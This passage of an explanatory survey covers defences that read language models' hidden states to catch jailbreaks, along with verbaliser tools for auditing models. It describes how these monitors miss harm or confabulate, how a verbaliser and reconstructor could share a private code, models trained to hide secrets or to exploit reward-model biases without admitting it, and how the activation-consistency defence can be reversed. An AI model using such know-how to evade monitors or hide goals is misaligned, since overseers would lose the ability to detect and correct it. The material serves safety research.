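Suppose z is a single number, the benign centre is 0, the harmful centre is 4, and both regions have a variance of 1. A token at 1 has a risk of 1 − 9 = −8, and a token at 3 has a risk of 9 − 1 = 8. TrajGuard smooths these values so that one odd token has little effect. If each new smoothed score is half the old score plus half the latest risk, and the reply moves from 1 to 3 and stays there, the score goes from −8 to 0, 4, 6 and 7. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at the fourth token, because TrajGuard requires three scores in a row at or above the threshold. If only one token were at 3, the score would rise to 0 and then fall to −4, with no alarm. (The real system also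 averages over eight tokens and eight layers.)

In Liu, Liu and colleagues' system, an alarm pauses the reply and prompts the model itself to classify the exchange so far as safe or unsafe. If the model classifies it as unsafe, the system ends the reply. Otherwise, the system resets the risk score and lets the model continue, so that an old false alarm does not cause new ones.

| Average success rate of 12 known attacks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
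|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 52% | 57% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, reading only the prompt | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| TrajGuard | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

TrajGuard did better than Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on three of the four models. TrajGuard also had access to the reply, so this is not a fair comparison of hidden states with text. It detected attacks after an average of 18 to 86 tokens, depending on the type of attack, and the user will already have seen those tokens unless the operator holds text back.

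On Vicuna, TrajGuard did not increase refusals of ordinary instructions, but it raised refusals of XSTest questions by 1.5 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.8 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard.

Most of this precision comes from the judge. Without it, false alarms on the harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 points. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that ignored the hidden states and called the judge every 40 tokens. Its false alarm rate was the same as the full system's, but it delayed each reply by 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. They do not report how many attacks this version stopped, so the experiment shows that following hidden states saves time, but not that it catches more attacks than regular checks by the same judge.

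### Predicting harm before it appears

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that tries to raise the alarm before harmful text appears, including harm that no single phrase reveals, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. It reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, and combines three scores for each token t:

g(t) = f(t) − α·c(t) + β·r(t)

The first score, f, estimates whether harmful content will begin within the next 16 tokens. Its training data mark where the harmful part of each reply starts. The second score, c, is high when the reply looks supportive or cautious, which helps avoid alarms on sensitive but appropriate answers. The third, r, measures whether the hidden state has moved away from a summary of the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. A running average then gives the latest g a weight of 0.3 and the previous average a weight of 0.7.

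For example, take α = 1 and β = 0.5, and suppose an emotional reply has f = 2 and r = 0.4 at every token. Then g is 0.7 if the reply is also supportive, with c = 1.5, and 2.7 if c is −0.5. Suppose the threshold is 1.39 (the value used with Qwen3 8B) and the running average starts at 0. With c = −0.5, the average is 0.81, 1.38 and 1.77 over the first three tokens, so the alarm goes off at the third. With c = 1.5, it never goes off.

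The supportive score made a large difference on Harmful Advice, a set of 550 replies. Adding c to f raised the AUROC with Qwen3 8B from 0.687 to 0.843, and using all three scores raised it to 0.858. The best text classifier had 0.822. On DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 replies whose safety often depends on the conversation, AERIC had 0.714 with Qwen3 8B and 0.718 with Gemma 4 E4B, compared with 0.686 for the best text classifier. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets, so AERIC's lead is uncertain. With an AUROC near 0.72, the monitor ranks more than a quarter of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order.

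Another experiment measured how early AERIC flags replies to two sets of openly harmful requests. It used a threshold that flagged at most 10% of safe replies in separate data. Within 64 tokens, AERIC flagged 47% to 74% of replies, depending on the model and the set of requests. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 7% to 33%, but at its default threshold, which may cause fewer false alarms. AERIC slowed generation with Qwen3 8B by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

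Between 74% and 93% of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens. This suggests that AERIC often reacts to the harmful request, which also affects the hidden states at those tokens, rather than to a gradual change in the reply. *AERIC* reports that the model was told not to refuse, but the experiment did not check which replies were harmful. The 10% limit on false alarms is also far too high for ordinary traffic.

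### Does a growing reply make harm easier to detect?

TrajGuard depends on harmful replies moving towards the harmful region as they grow. Other researchers found that harmful and harmless replies become harder to tell apart as they grow. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how likely chat models were to produce each successive token of existing harmful replies. The first token was unlikely, as safety training intends, but after one or two tokens the rest became much more likely. From the second token to the eighth, the chat version of Llama 3 8B was about as likely to continue the harmful reply as the version without safety training, and sometimes more likely.

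In the version for NDSS, a security conference, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that the hidden states of safe and harmful replies also become less separable as generation proceeds. They suspect that safety training contains too few examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then becomes safe. The first few tokens therefore determine whether a model complies, before much of the evidence is available. The researchers retrained models to keep the hidden states separable for longer.

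*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) recovers the information without retraining. Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header, and safety training repeatedly teaches them to refuse immediately after it. The researchers inserted the header partway through a reply, in a temporary copy of the computation, and read the hidden state there. As replies grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate at the inserted header but harder at the last ordinary token. Linear probes at the header classified over 99.5% of validation examples correctly across several model families.

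The system repeats this check about every 100 tokens and reuses stored calculations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation. One version lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header and stops the reply if those tokens contain a refusal. The other applies a linear probe to the header's hidden state.

The version without a probe also works on models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. When a harmful reply was 100 tokens long, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue it less than 25% of the time. With the inserted header, it refused more than 95% of the time, even at 500 tokens. In open models, the probe version stopped nearly all harmful replies at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also reduced the success rate of known jailbreak prompts from over 50% to under 3%, with very few refusals of harmless requests. With a check every 100 tokens, though, a user could still receive up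 to 100 tokens of harmful text before the check catches it.

These results may be compatible with TrajGuard's, because averaging over several tokens and layers, as TrajGuard does, may recover a signal that is too noisy in any single state. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ also benefited from averaging over tokens. But TrajGuard raised many false alarms without the judge, so its regions cannot separate replies very cleanly. None of these papers applies another's measurement to the same replies, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the method. The header result suggests that the position of the hidden states a monitor reads can matter more than their number.

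### Movement and meaning

Yona and colleagues asked for defences that monitor how the meaning of representations changes. The methods above mostly do something narrower, comparing hidden states with references fixed in advance, such as HERALD's directions or TrajGuard's regions. They can detect a hidden state moving towards a harmful reference, but not a change in what the reference stands for.

If a long conversation reversed the harm direction for its topic, as Lampinen and colleagues found for factuality, a curve that would normally rise to 0.45 might fall to −0.45. HERALD would then probably classify the request as harmless. Reading more layers would not help if the reversal persisted through the later layers, as it did for factuality. None of these trajectory papers tests whether harm directions reverse this way.

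HERALD handles change across layers by fitting a separate direction at each one. These directions are stable across samples. When Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted them to separate sets of prompts, the cosine similarity was above 0.97 at every layer. But this does not show that the directions stay valid during a conversation. Handling change over time in the same way would require a new direction for each stage of the conversation. That is much harder because conversations differ, whereas every prompt passes through the same layers. The directions would have to be fitted to hidden states from that particular conversation, so labelled examples from ordinary prompts would not be enough.

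A judge that reads the text doesn't depend on what a direction means. But in TrajGuard the judge runs only after an alarm based on hidden states, so a reversed reference could keep the judge from running. Any-Depth Alignment avoids that problem by checking at regular intervals. The header it inserts might also return the model partly to its usual assistant role, which would make a fixed probe more reliable. This is a guess, because Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested harmful replies and known jailbreaks, not conversations that gradually change the model's role.

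## Can hidden states be translated into words?

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe hidden states in words. Unlike the monitors described so far, it doesn't need anyone to choose a property or a reference in advance. If a conversation gives an innocent word a harmful meaning, a probe for harmfulness detects this only if the new meaning appears along the direction the probe learned. The verbaliser could name the new meaning, because ordinary language already has words for it.

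Patchscopes, described earlier, translates hidden states into words without any training. Researchers have since trained two kinds of verbaliser: activation oracles, which answer questions about hidden states, and natural language autoencoders, which describe them without a question. But a verbaliser's weights do not change during the conversation, so if the target model (the one under inspection) starts to represent a concept in an unfamiliar way, the verbaliser may describe it wrongly.

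### Answering questions about a hidden state

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's hidden states. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state, and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At an early layer of the oracle, the researchers rescale each hidden state v and add it to the placeholder's own hidden state h:

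h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the method doubles v and adds (6, 8). This rescaling lets one oracle accept hidden states from different layers, whose lengths may differ.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three types of task. In the first, it answers questions about instructions that the target model received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes/no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text that produced the hidden states. This third task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. Training took 10 GPU hours for an oracle with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU hours for one with 70 billion.

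Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another set of models adapts its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing what it is. A third test uses a model that follows encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracles had been trained only on hidden states from the original models.

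On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier method that reads hidden states named it 4% of the time. The oracle found 59% of the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. A fourth test used models fine-tuned on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The oracle was given the difference between the hidden states of the fine-tuned and original models. Across the four tests, the oracles did at least as well as the best earlier method that reads internals, and on three they did at least as well as any earlier method. The earlier methods needed up to four steps designed for each task, whereas the oracle needed one question.

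An auditor who uses an oracle has to know what to ask, and the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a confident but made-up explanation about brand names, which had nothing to do with the request.

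### Describing a hidden state without a question

A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for a question by training two models together. The verbaliser V receives a hidden state h and writes a text z. The reconstructor R receives only that text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of |h − R(z)|², with z written by V(h)

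At each training step, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a batch of hidden states and sample descriptions of each. The closer a description's reconstruction is to h, the higher its reward, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write high-reward descriptions. At the same time, supervised training adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild h more accurately from those descriptions.

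The verbaliser is a copy of the target model, and the reconstructor is another copy that stops at the layer h came from. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's hidden state at that layer comes from reading a description rather than the original text. The reconstructor therefore multiplies this state by a learned matrix and adds a constant vector to estimate h.

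Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense when given hidden states instead of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would need to track in each text to predict the next token. They acknowledge that this first stage can introduce biases. The descriptions keep the style of Claude's summaries throughout the later training.

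They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The summaries alone produced an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

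The method helped Anthropic explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, a fault that nobody would have thought to train a probe for. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty data and found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

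### Why a false description can earn a high reward

Training can favour a false description over a true one, because the reward depends on how well the reconstructor can use the description. Suppose a toy hidden state is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents Korean history and the second represents official records. The text is about Korean historical records but names no particular source. A true but vague description, "a text about Korean history", might lead the reconstructor to (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. A false description, "the text quotes the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*", names a real set of royal annals and might lead to (0.6, 0.8), at a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The false description would therefore earn the higher reward.

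Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this error in a description of a text about Korean records. False claims about the text were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All of these checks concern claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

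The two models could also develop a private code, putting information in the description that a human reader would not see. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The final versions showed little sign of a code, since shuffling the points in their descriptions, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with a separate reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbaliser, because a description that worked only with the reconstructor it was trained with would raise suspicion of such a code.

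A verbaliser could also earn a high reward by summarising the text that the target model read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that publicly released autoencoders mostly do this, with many invented quotations. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another, but with a loss in accuracy equivalent to 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The information that carries over between models is probably about the text, not about how a particular model processes it. That may be enough to detect a disguised request, but it would not reveal reasoning that a model never writes down.

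### Finding what a model does not say

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether descriptions of hidden states reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 represents its situation as a test when its text never mentions this. They described the hidden states at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's own text did not mention a test in any transcript. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

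There is no direct way to verify what the model represented, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the results in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the flagged share or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they edited. They conclude that the method is useful for comparing conditions but does not measure how strongly the model represents being tested.

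On an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the text did. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the descriptions did not refer to testing even at tokens next to an explicit mention of it. A description that leaves something out is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

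The researchers also gave the autoencoder to AI agents auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden objective. This model had learned from an invented Oxford paper that reward models, which score responses during training, share certain biases. It had also learned to exploit these biases without admitting it. Agents with the autoencoder identified this cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without it, even when they could not search the training data. The autoencoder's training text did not include the invented paper.

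However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have retrieved the invented paper from its own weights rather than from the hidden state. This is a problem for a monitor, which has to report what a hidden state contains at a particular moment, but it matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective.

### Three harder audits

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed three tests with known or nearly known answers, all using Qwen3-8B:

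- **Latent knowledge.** The autoencoder has to reveal something the model cannot report reliably, such as a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English.
- **Hint influence.** The model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model gets the last question wrong, a judge has to tell from the description whether the mark caused the mistake. The researchers know the answer because they also ask the question without the mark.
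- **Fabrication.** A broken tool makes a clerical task impossible, and the model invents a result without admitting it. A judge checks whether the description indicates that the result is invented.

In the latent knowledge test, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight hidden states than from the document, for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source. The hidden states gave access to information that Qwen could not report but a stronger model could find in the text. This fits the earlier finding that a capable text classifier can often match a probe on requests and replies.

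Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser access to more of the model's computation. The standard verbaliser reads one token's hidden state at layer 24. Theirs reads that token's states at layers 8 to 35, along with a learned weighted average of the layer-24 states at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the current token's state at layer 24. Reading several layers helped the verbaliser detect concepts injected at layer 12 and recover Taboo words that were easier to read in early layers. Adding the earlier tokens helped it identify a book's period but made little difference elsewhere.

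During a final 50 rounds of training, they rewarded the verbaliser for true claims about the text and penalised it for false ones. These claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting injected concepts. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The judge could check claims only against the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about what the model is doing internally.

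Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the scores diverged and more training did not always help, even though reconstruction kept improving.

| Test by Bazzani and Mossing | Change after the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Naming Taboo words and injected concepts | Kept improving for most of training |
| Hint influence and blogger's age | Little change |
| Period of a book and methods used in mental arithmetic | Declined |

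They suggest that the declining scores measure information that contributes little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser gradually replaces it with other details. The flat scores may reflect information that was never in the hidden states. An operator choosing when to stop training would therefore need to watch the relevant audits as well as the FVE.

### Reading the state or guessing from context?

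A verbaliser is itself a language model, so a correct description may come from what it learned in training rather than from the hidden state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions such as which currency a country uses. The verbaliser receives the hidden states of a model that has processed text about the country, and must then name the currency. The paper tests two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the latter of which activation oracles extend. It compares both with a model of the same type that receives only the text and the question.

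| Average accuracy in six tests by Li and colleagues | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method did better than reading the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the original text from Llama's hidden states, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which was about as accurate as LIT on most of the tests. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by working out roughly what the text said and answering from general knowledge.

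In a further experiment, the verbaliser and the target model had different knowledge. When the verbaliser had learned facts that the target had not, it often answered with those facts. A monitor with this fault might report that a model is planning something when the verbaliser has only inferred what a model in that situation might plan.

These experiments show that the earlier tests were inadequate and that verbalisers can answer from what they learned in training, but hidden states may still contribute in some cases. Taboo is a better test because an oracle trained only on the original model can't have learned which word is secret. Hints in the target model's replies could still help the oracle guess it.

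Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, largely removed that opportunity. They gave the same prompt to an original model and its Taboo version, and subtracted one hidden state from the other at the same token:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The text is identical for both models, so Δ reflects only what fine-tuning changed. When the researchers gave Δ to a verbaliser trained on the original model, it produced the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens were in the fixed instructions before the user's prompt. No hint or reply had appeared by then, so the secret word must have come from the hidden states.

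Another experiment used vectors that no text had produced. The researchers combined the hidden states for three words in an analogy, such as "king" − "man" + "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned the fourth word, "queen". With hidden states taken at each word's own token, 80% to 87% of descriptions mentioned the fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies in which the hidden state for "woman" alone never led to a mention of "queen". What the verbaliser had learned about analogies might have helped, but it still had to read the right words from the combined vector.

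Using this method as an audit requires access to the original model. On models fine-tuned to give bad advice, it did worse than the best existing methods for comparing models, though better than a method that uses only outputs. Karvonen and colleagues also raise the concern that fine-tuning on a narrow task, as in such tests, can leave unusually clear traces in hidden states. A meaning that shifts during an ordinary conversation might be much harder to read.

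### When training teaches a verbaliser to ignore something

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training an oracle on the model it will monitor can make it worse at reading that model's hidden states, although such training seems sensible because fine-tuning changes hidden states. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret, and trained an oracle on each copy. They then tested how often different oracles could name the secret word.

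| Oracle tested by Bersia and Gaintseva | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 94% |
| Trained on a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| Trained on a model with the same secret word | 35% |

These results are for models that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on Taboo. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse, and the differences between oracles were smaller. Karvonen and colleagues reported a far lower score for Taboo, but they used a different target model and different prompts.

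The oracles trained on the same secret word could often still name other words. A probe could detect the secret word inside the oracle even when its answers left it out, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to put it into words. This is probably because the secret word affected nearly every hidden state in training but was rarely the right answer, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

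A monitor could have the same fault if its developers trained it on a model that already had a hidden goal. The goal might affect every training example without appearing in any of the labels. One way to look for such gaps would be to keep an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model and compare its answers with the monitor's. The earlier version would have to predate the goal, and its oracle would still have to work on the new model's hidden states.

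### Information that may not reach words

Even a verbaliser with no blind spots of this kind might not be able to describe everything that affects a model's behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers investigated which parts of a hidden state Claude can report, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They estimated how a small change to a hidden state at layer l affects the final hidden states at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

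J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J(l) and then applying the unembedding matrix gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later. This method, called the Jacobian lens, gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and a hidden state's "J-space" component is the part that a few of these directions can represent.

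This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states, but had a large effect on what Claude reported. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers built a vector for each item and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing one item's inside part with another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials.

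The model can use information without making it reportable in this way. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width, but a number for the width appeared in the J-space only when a question required it.

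The experiments concern what Claude itself can report, whereas a trained verbaliser receives the whole vector, so they don't show that a verbaliser can't describe 90% of a hidden state. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstruct 60% to 80% of the variance, although this comparison is rough because the models and measurements differ. Some of that success may arise because certain parts of a hidden state usually occur together, which lets the reconstructor fill in information missing from the description.

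The results suggest a possible failure in which a model responds to a hidden trigger through automatic processing that never becomes available for report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model cannot describe its own trigger but methods that analyse its internals can detect it. They don't know whether a verbaliser would also detect the trigger. There is some reason for optimism about disguised requests, because interpreting them is probably closer to the flexible reasoning that depends on the J-space, but these experiments do not test such requests.

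### The cost of a description

The system built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses about 500 tokens for each description. They consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the descriptions would total about 5 million tokens. We can estimate the computation needed for a whole service by assuming that an average exchange has 1,000 tokens, that the verbaliser is as large as the target model, and that each token takes the same amount of computation.

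Describing every token of every exchange would then require 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 tokens, or 500 times the target model's computation. The table compares this with options that need less computation. Its last two columns use the share of exchanges that the probe escalated and the share that the whole system flagged in Anthropic's production cascade.

| Extra computation, as a multiple of the target model's own | All exchanges | 5.5% of exchanges | 0.05% of exchanges |
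|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 500 | 27.5 | 0.25 |
| One description for every 64 tokens | 8 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Ten selected tokens per exchange | 5 | 0.28 | 0.0025 |

Even if a probe selects which exchanges to escalate, describing every token in them would take far more compute than running the model. Describing ten neighbouring tokens would be feasible and would let the operator check which claims recur, but choosing the right ten is difficult.

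Bazzani and Mossing tried to cover more text by averaging hidden states over windows of up to 256 tokens and describing each average. Wider windows made Taboo words harder to find, because these words appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the reply. Fabrication became easier to find as the window grew, until the window was longer than the fabricated passage. Averaging could therefore hide a harmful meaning confined to one word, but might make one that affects a whole paragraph clearer.

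An activation oracle could use much less compute to answer a single question. If it read all 1,000 hidden states and answered in 20 tokens, it would process about as many tokens as the target model did. However, the operator would have to choose the question in advance, and would not find meanings that nobody had thought to ask about.

Using a probe as the trigger also limits what an operator can discover, so the operator could describe a random sample of exchanges the probe did not flag. Describing ten tokens from 1% of exchanges would add about 5% to the target model's computation. The sample would be too small to stop most attacks as they happen, but it could show the operator what kinds of meaning the probe was missing.

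## Can a model be trained or steered so that its internal states stay safe?

The other defence Yona and colleagues asked for is a model that is inherently robust to changes of meaning. Such a model would not turn a harmful hidden state into a harmful answer, or would represent a disguised request the same way as a plain one. Developers can try to achieve this by training the model's weights or steering the model.

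### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to disrupt their own hidden states when they start to write something harmful. They argued that this should work even against unfamiliar attacks, because attackers can word a request in countless ways but the internal process that produces the harmful answer doesn't depend on the wording.

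The method compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy in training. For harmful text, it uses a rerouting loss, and for ordinary conversations and refusals, a retention loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

retention loss = |h_new − h_old|

Suppose a harmful text has the hidden state (3, 4) in the original model and (4, 3) in the new one. The cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 0.96. If training turns the state to (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the original, the loss is 0. Pushing the state further, toward the exact opposite, doesn't lower the loss, because the loss is the maximum of the cosine similarity and zero. For a harmless text, moving the state from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5) gives a loss of 0.5. At the start of training, only the rerouting loss for harmful texts counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

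A model that refuses well rarely enters the harmful states that this training needs. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the users' requests from the harmful examples and kept only the replies. Across tests with no attack and with nine kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, while scores for ordinary conversation barely changed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later defeated the released models every time in tests with full access to them.

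The argument for circuit breakers also assumes that harmful replies produce similar hidden states. If a reply keeps using an innocent word in a new, harmful sense, its hidden states may not resemble those of the harmful replies used in training. The circuit-breaker experiments predate the attack that Yona and colleagues described, so they don't test this.

### Training against the worst change

Latent adversarial training doesn't rely on a collection of harmful states. It searches for small changes to the hidden states that would make the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite them. If f turns a prompt x into hidden states and g turns those into a reply, the basic objective is

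min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, y is the safe reply, and L is a loss that is high when the model is unlikely to give that reply. The inner search looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that does the most damage. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage, and the two steps alternate.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99, and three permitted changes would lower this to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct, because the loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The inner search selects the third change, which raises the loss to −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so training can then teach the model to refuse despite that change.

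*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted version, which searches for the change that makes a particular harmful reply most likely. The untargeted version above did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

They combined their method with refusal training and with similar training on the model's input vectors. With this combination, the attack that had worked best against the original Llama 3 8B succeeded 6.8% of the time, down from 48.8%. Refusal training alone reduced the success rate to 13.5%. Because the combination included training on input vectors, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the changes to later hidden states.

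This approach is attractive for the problem of shifting meanings because it doesn't depend on what text would cause a given change in the hidden states. But the training covers only changes up to size ε, and a long conversation might move the hidden states further.

### Matching a disguised request to a plain one

Activation Consistency Training comes closest to making a model robust to different presentations of the same request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) pairs plain harmful requests with rewrites that get the original model to comply. The training makes certain hidden states for each rewrite match those for the plain request, so that the model will respond to both in the same way.

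The two prompts may have no words in common, but the same fixed tokens follow both. These tokens end the user's turn, open the assistant's turn and, in a reasoning model, begin the chain of thought. There are usually about six. (Any-Depth Alignment, described earlier, reads hidden states at similar tokens.) At each of these tokens, after every layer, the training minimises

loss = Σ |h_new(rewrite) − h_old(plain)|²

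where h_old comes from a frozen copy of the original model. A similar loss on harmless prompts keeps their states in place. The match does not make the two prompts equivalent, because the model can still draw on the rewrite's wording through attention as it writes the reply.

Output consistency training uses the same pairs, but trains the model to answer the rewrite with the response that the original model gave to the plain request, including the whole chain of thought. That response can be thousands of tokens long, whereas activation consistency training needs only the prompts.

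Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models with about 100 pairs each. They then tested the models on new requests, using fixed attacks and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each version of each model. The trained attacker had up to 40 attempts per request, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt worked.

| Attack success rate in tests by Shah and colleagues | Fixed: original | Fixed: activation consistency | Fixed: output consistency | Trained: original | Trained: activation consistency | Trained: output consistency |
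|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |

Output consistency did better against the fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, but each test used about 100 requests, so these differences could be due to chance. The trained attacker's average success rate was about 10% against activation consistency and 28% against output consistency. Since both methods used identical pairs, this is fairly direct evidence that training on hidden states can generalise better than training on outputs. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can compute gradients through the model, and expect that such attackers might get past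 either defence.

Another experiment suggests why the two methods differ. The researchers replaced each trained model's chain of thought with one from the original model that ended in a decision to comply. The models trained with activation consistency still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained with output consistency lost much of their robustness. Output consistency had apparently taught models to reason their way to a refusal, whereas activation consistency seems to determine the refusal before the reasoning starts.

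The simplicity of the change also makes it easier to undo. The researchers averaged the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states to get one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse the jailbreaks, and at moderate strength the model still answered nearly all harmless prompts. Subtracting them from the trained model made it comply with most jailbreaks again. Users could do the same to any model whose weights are released, so its developer can't rely on this defence.

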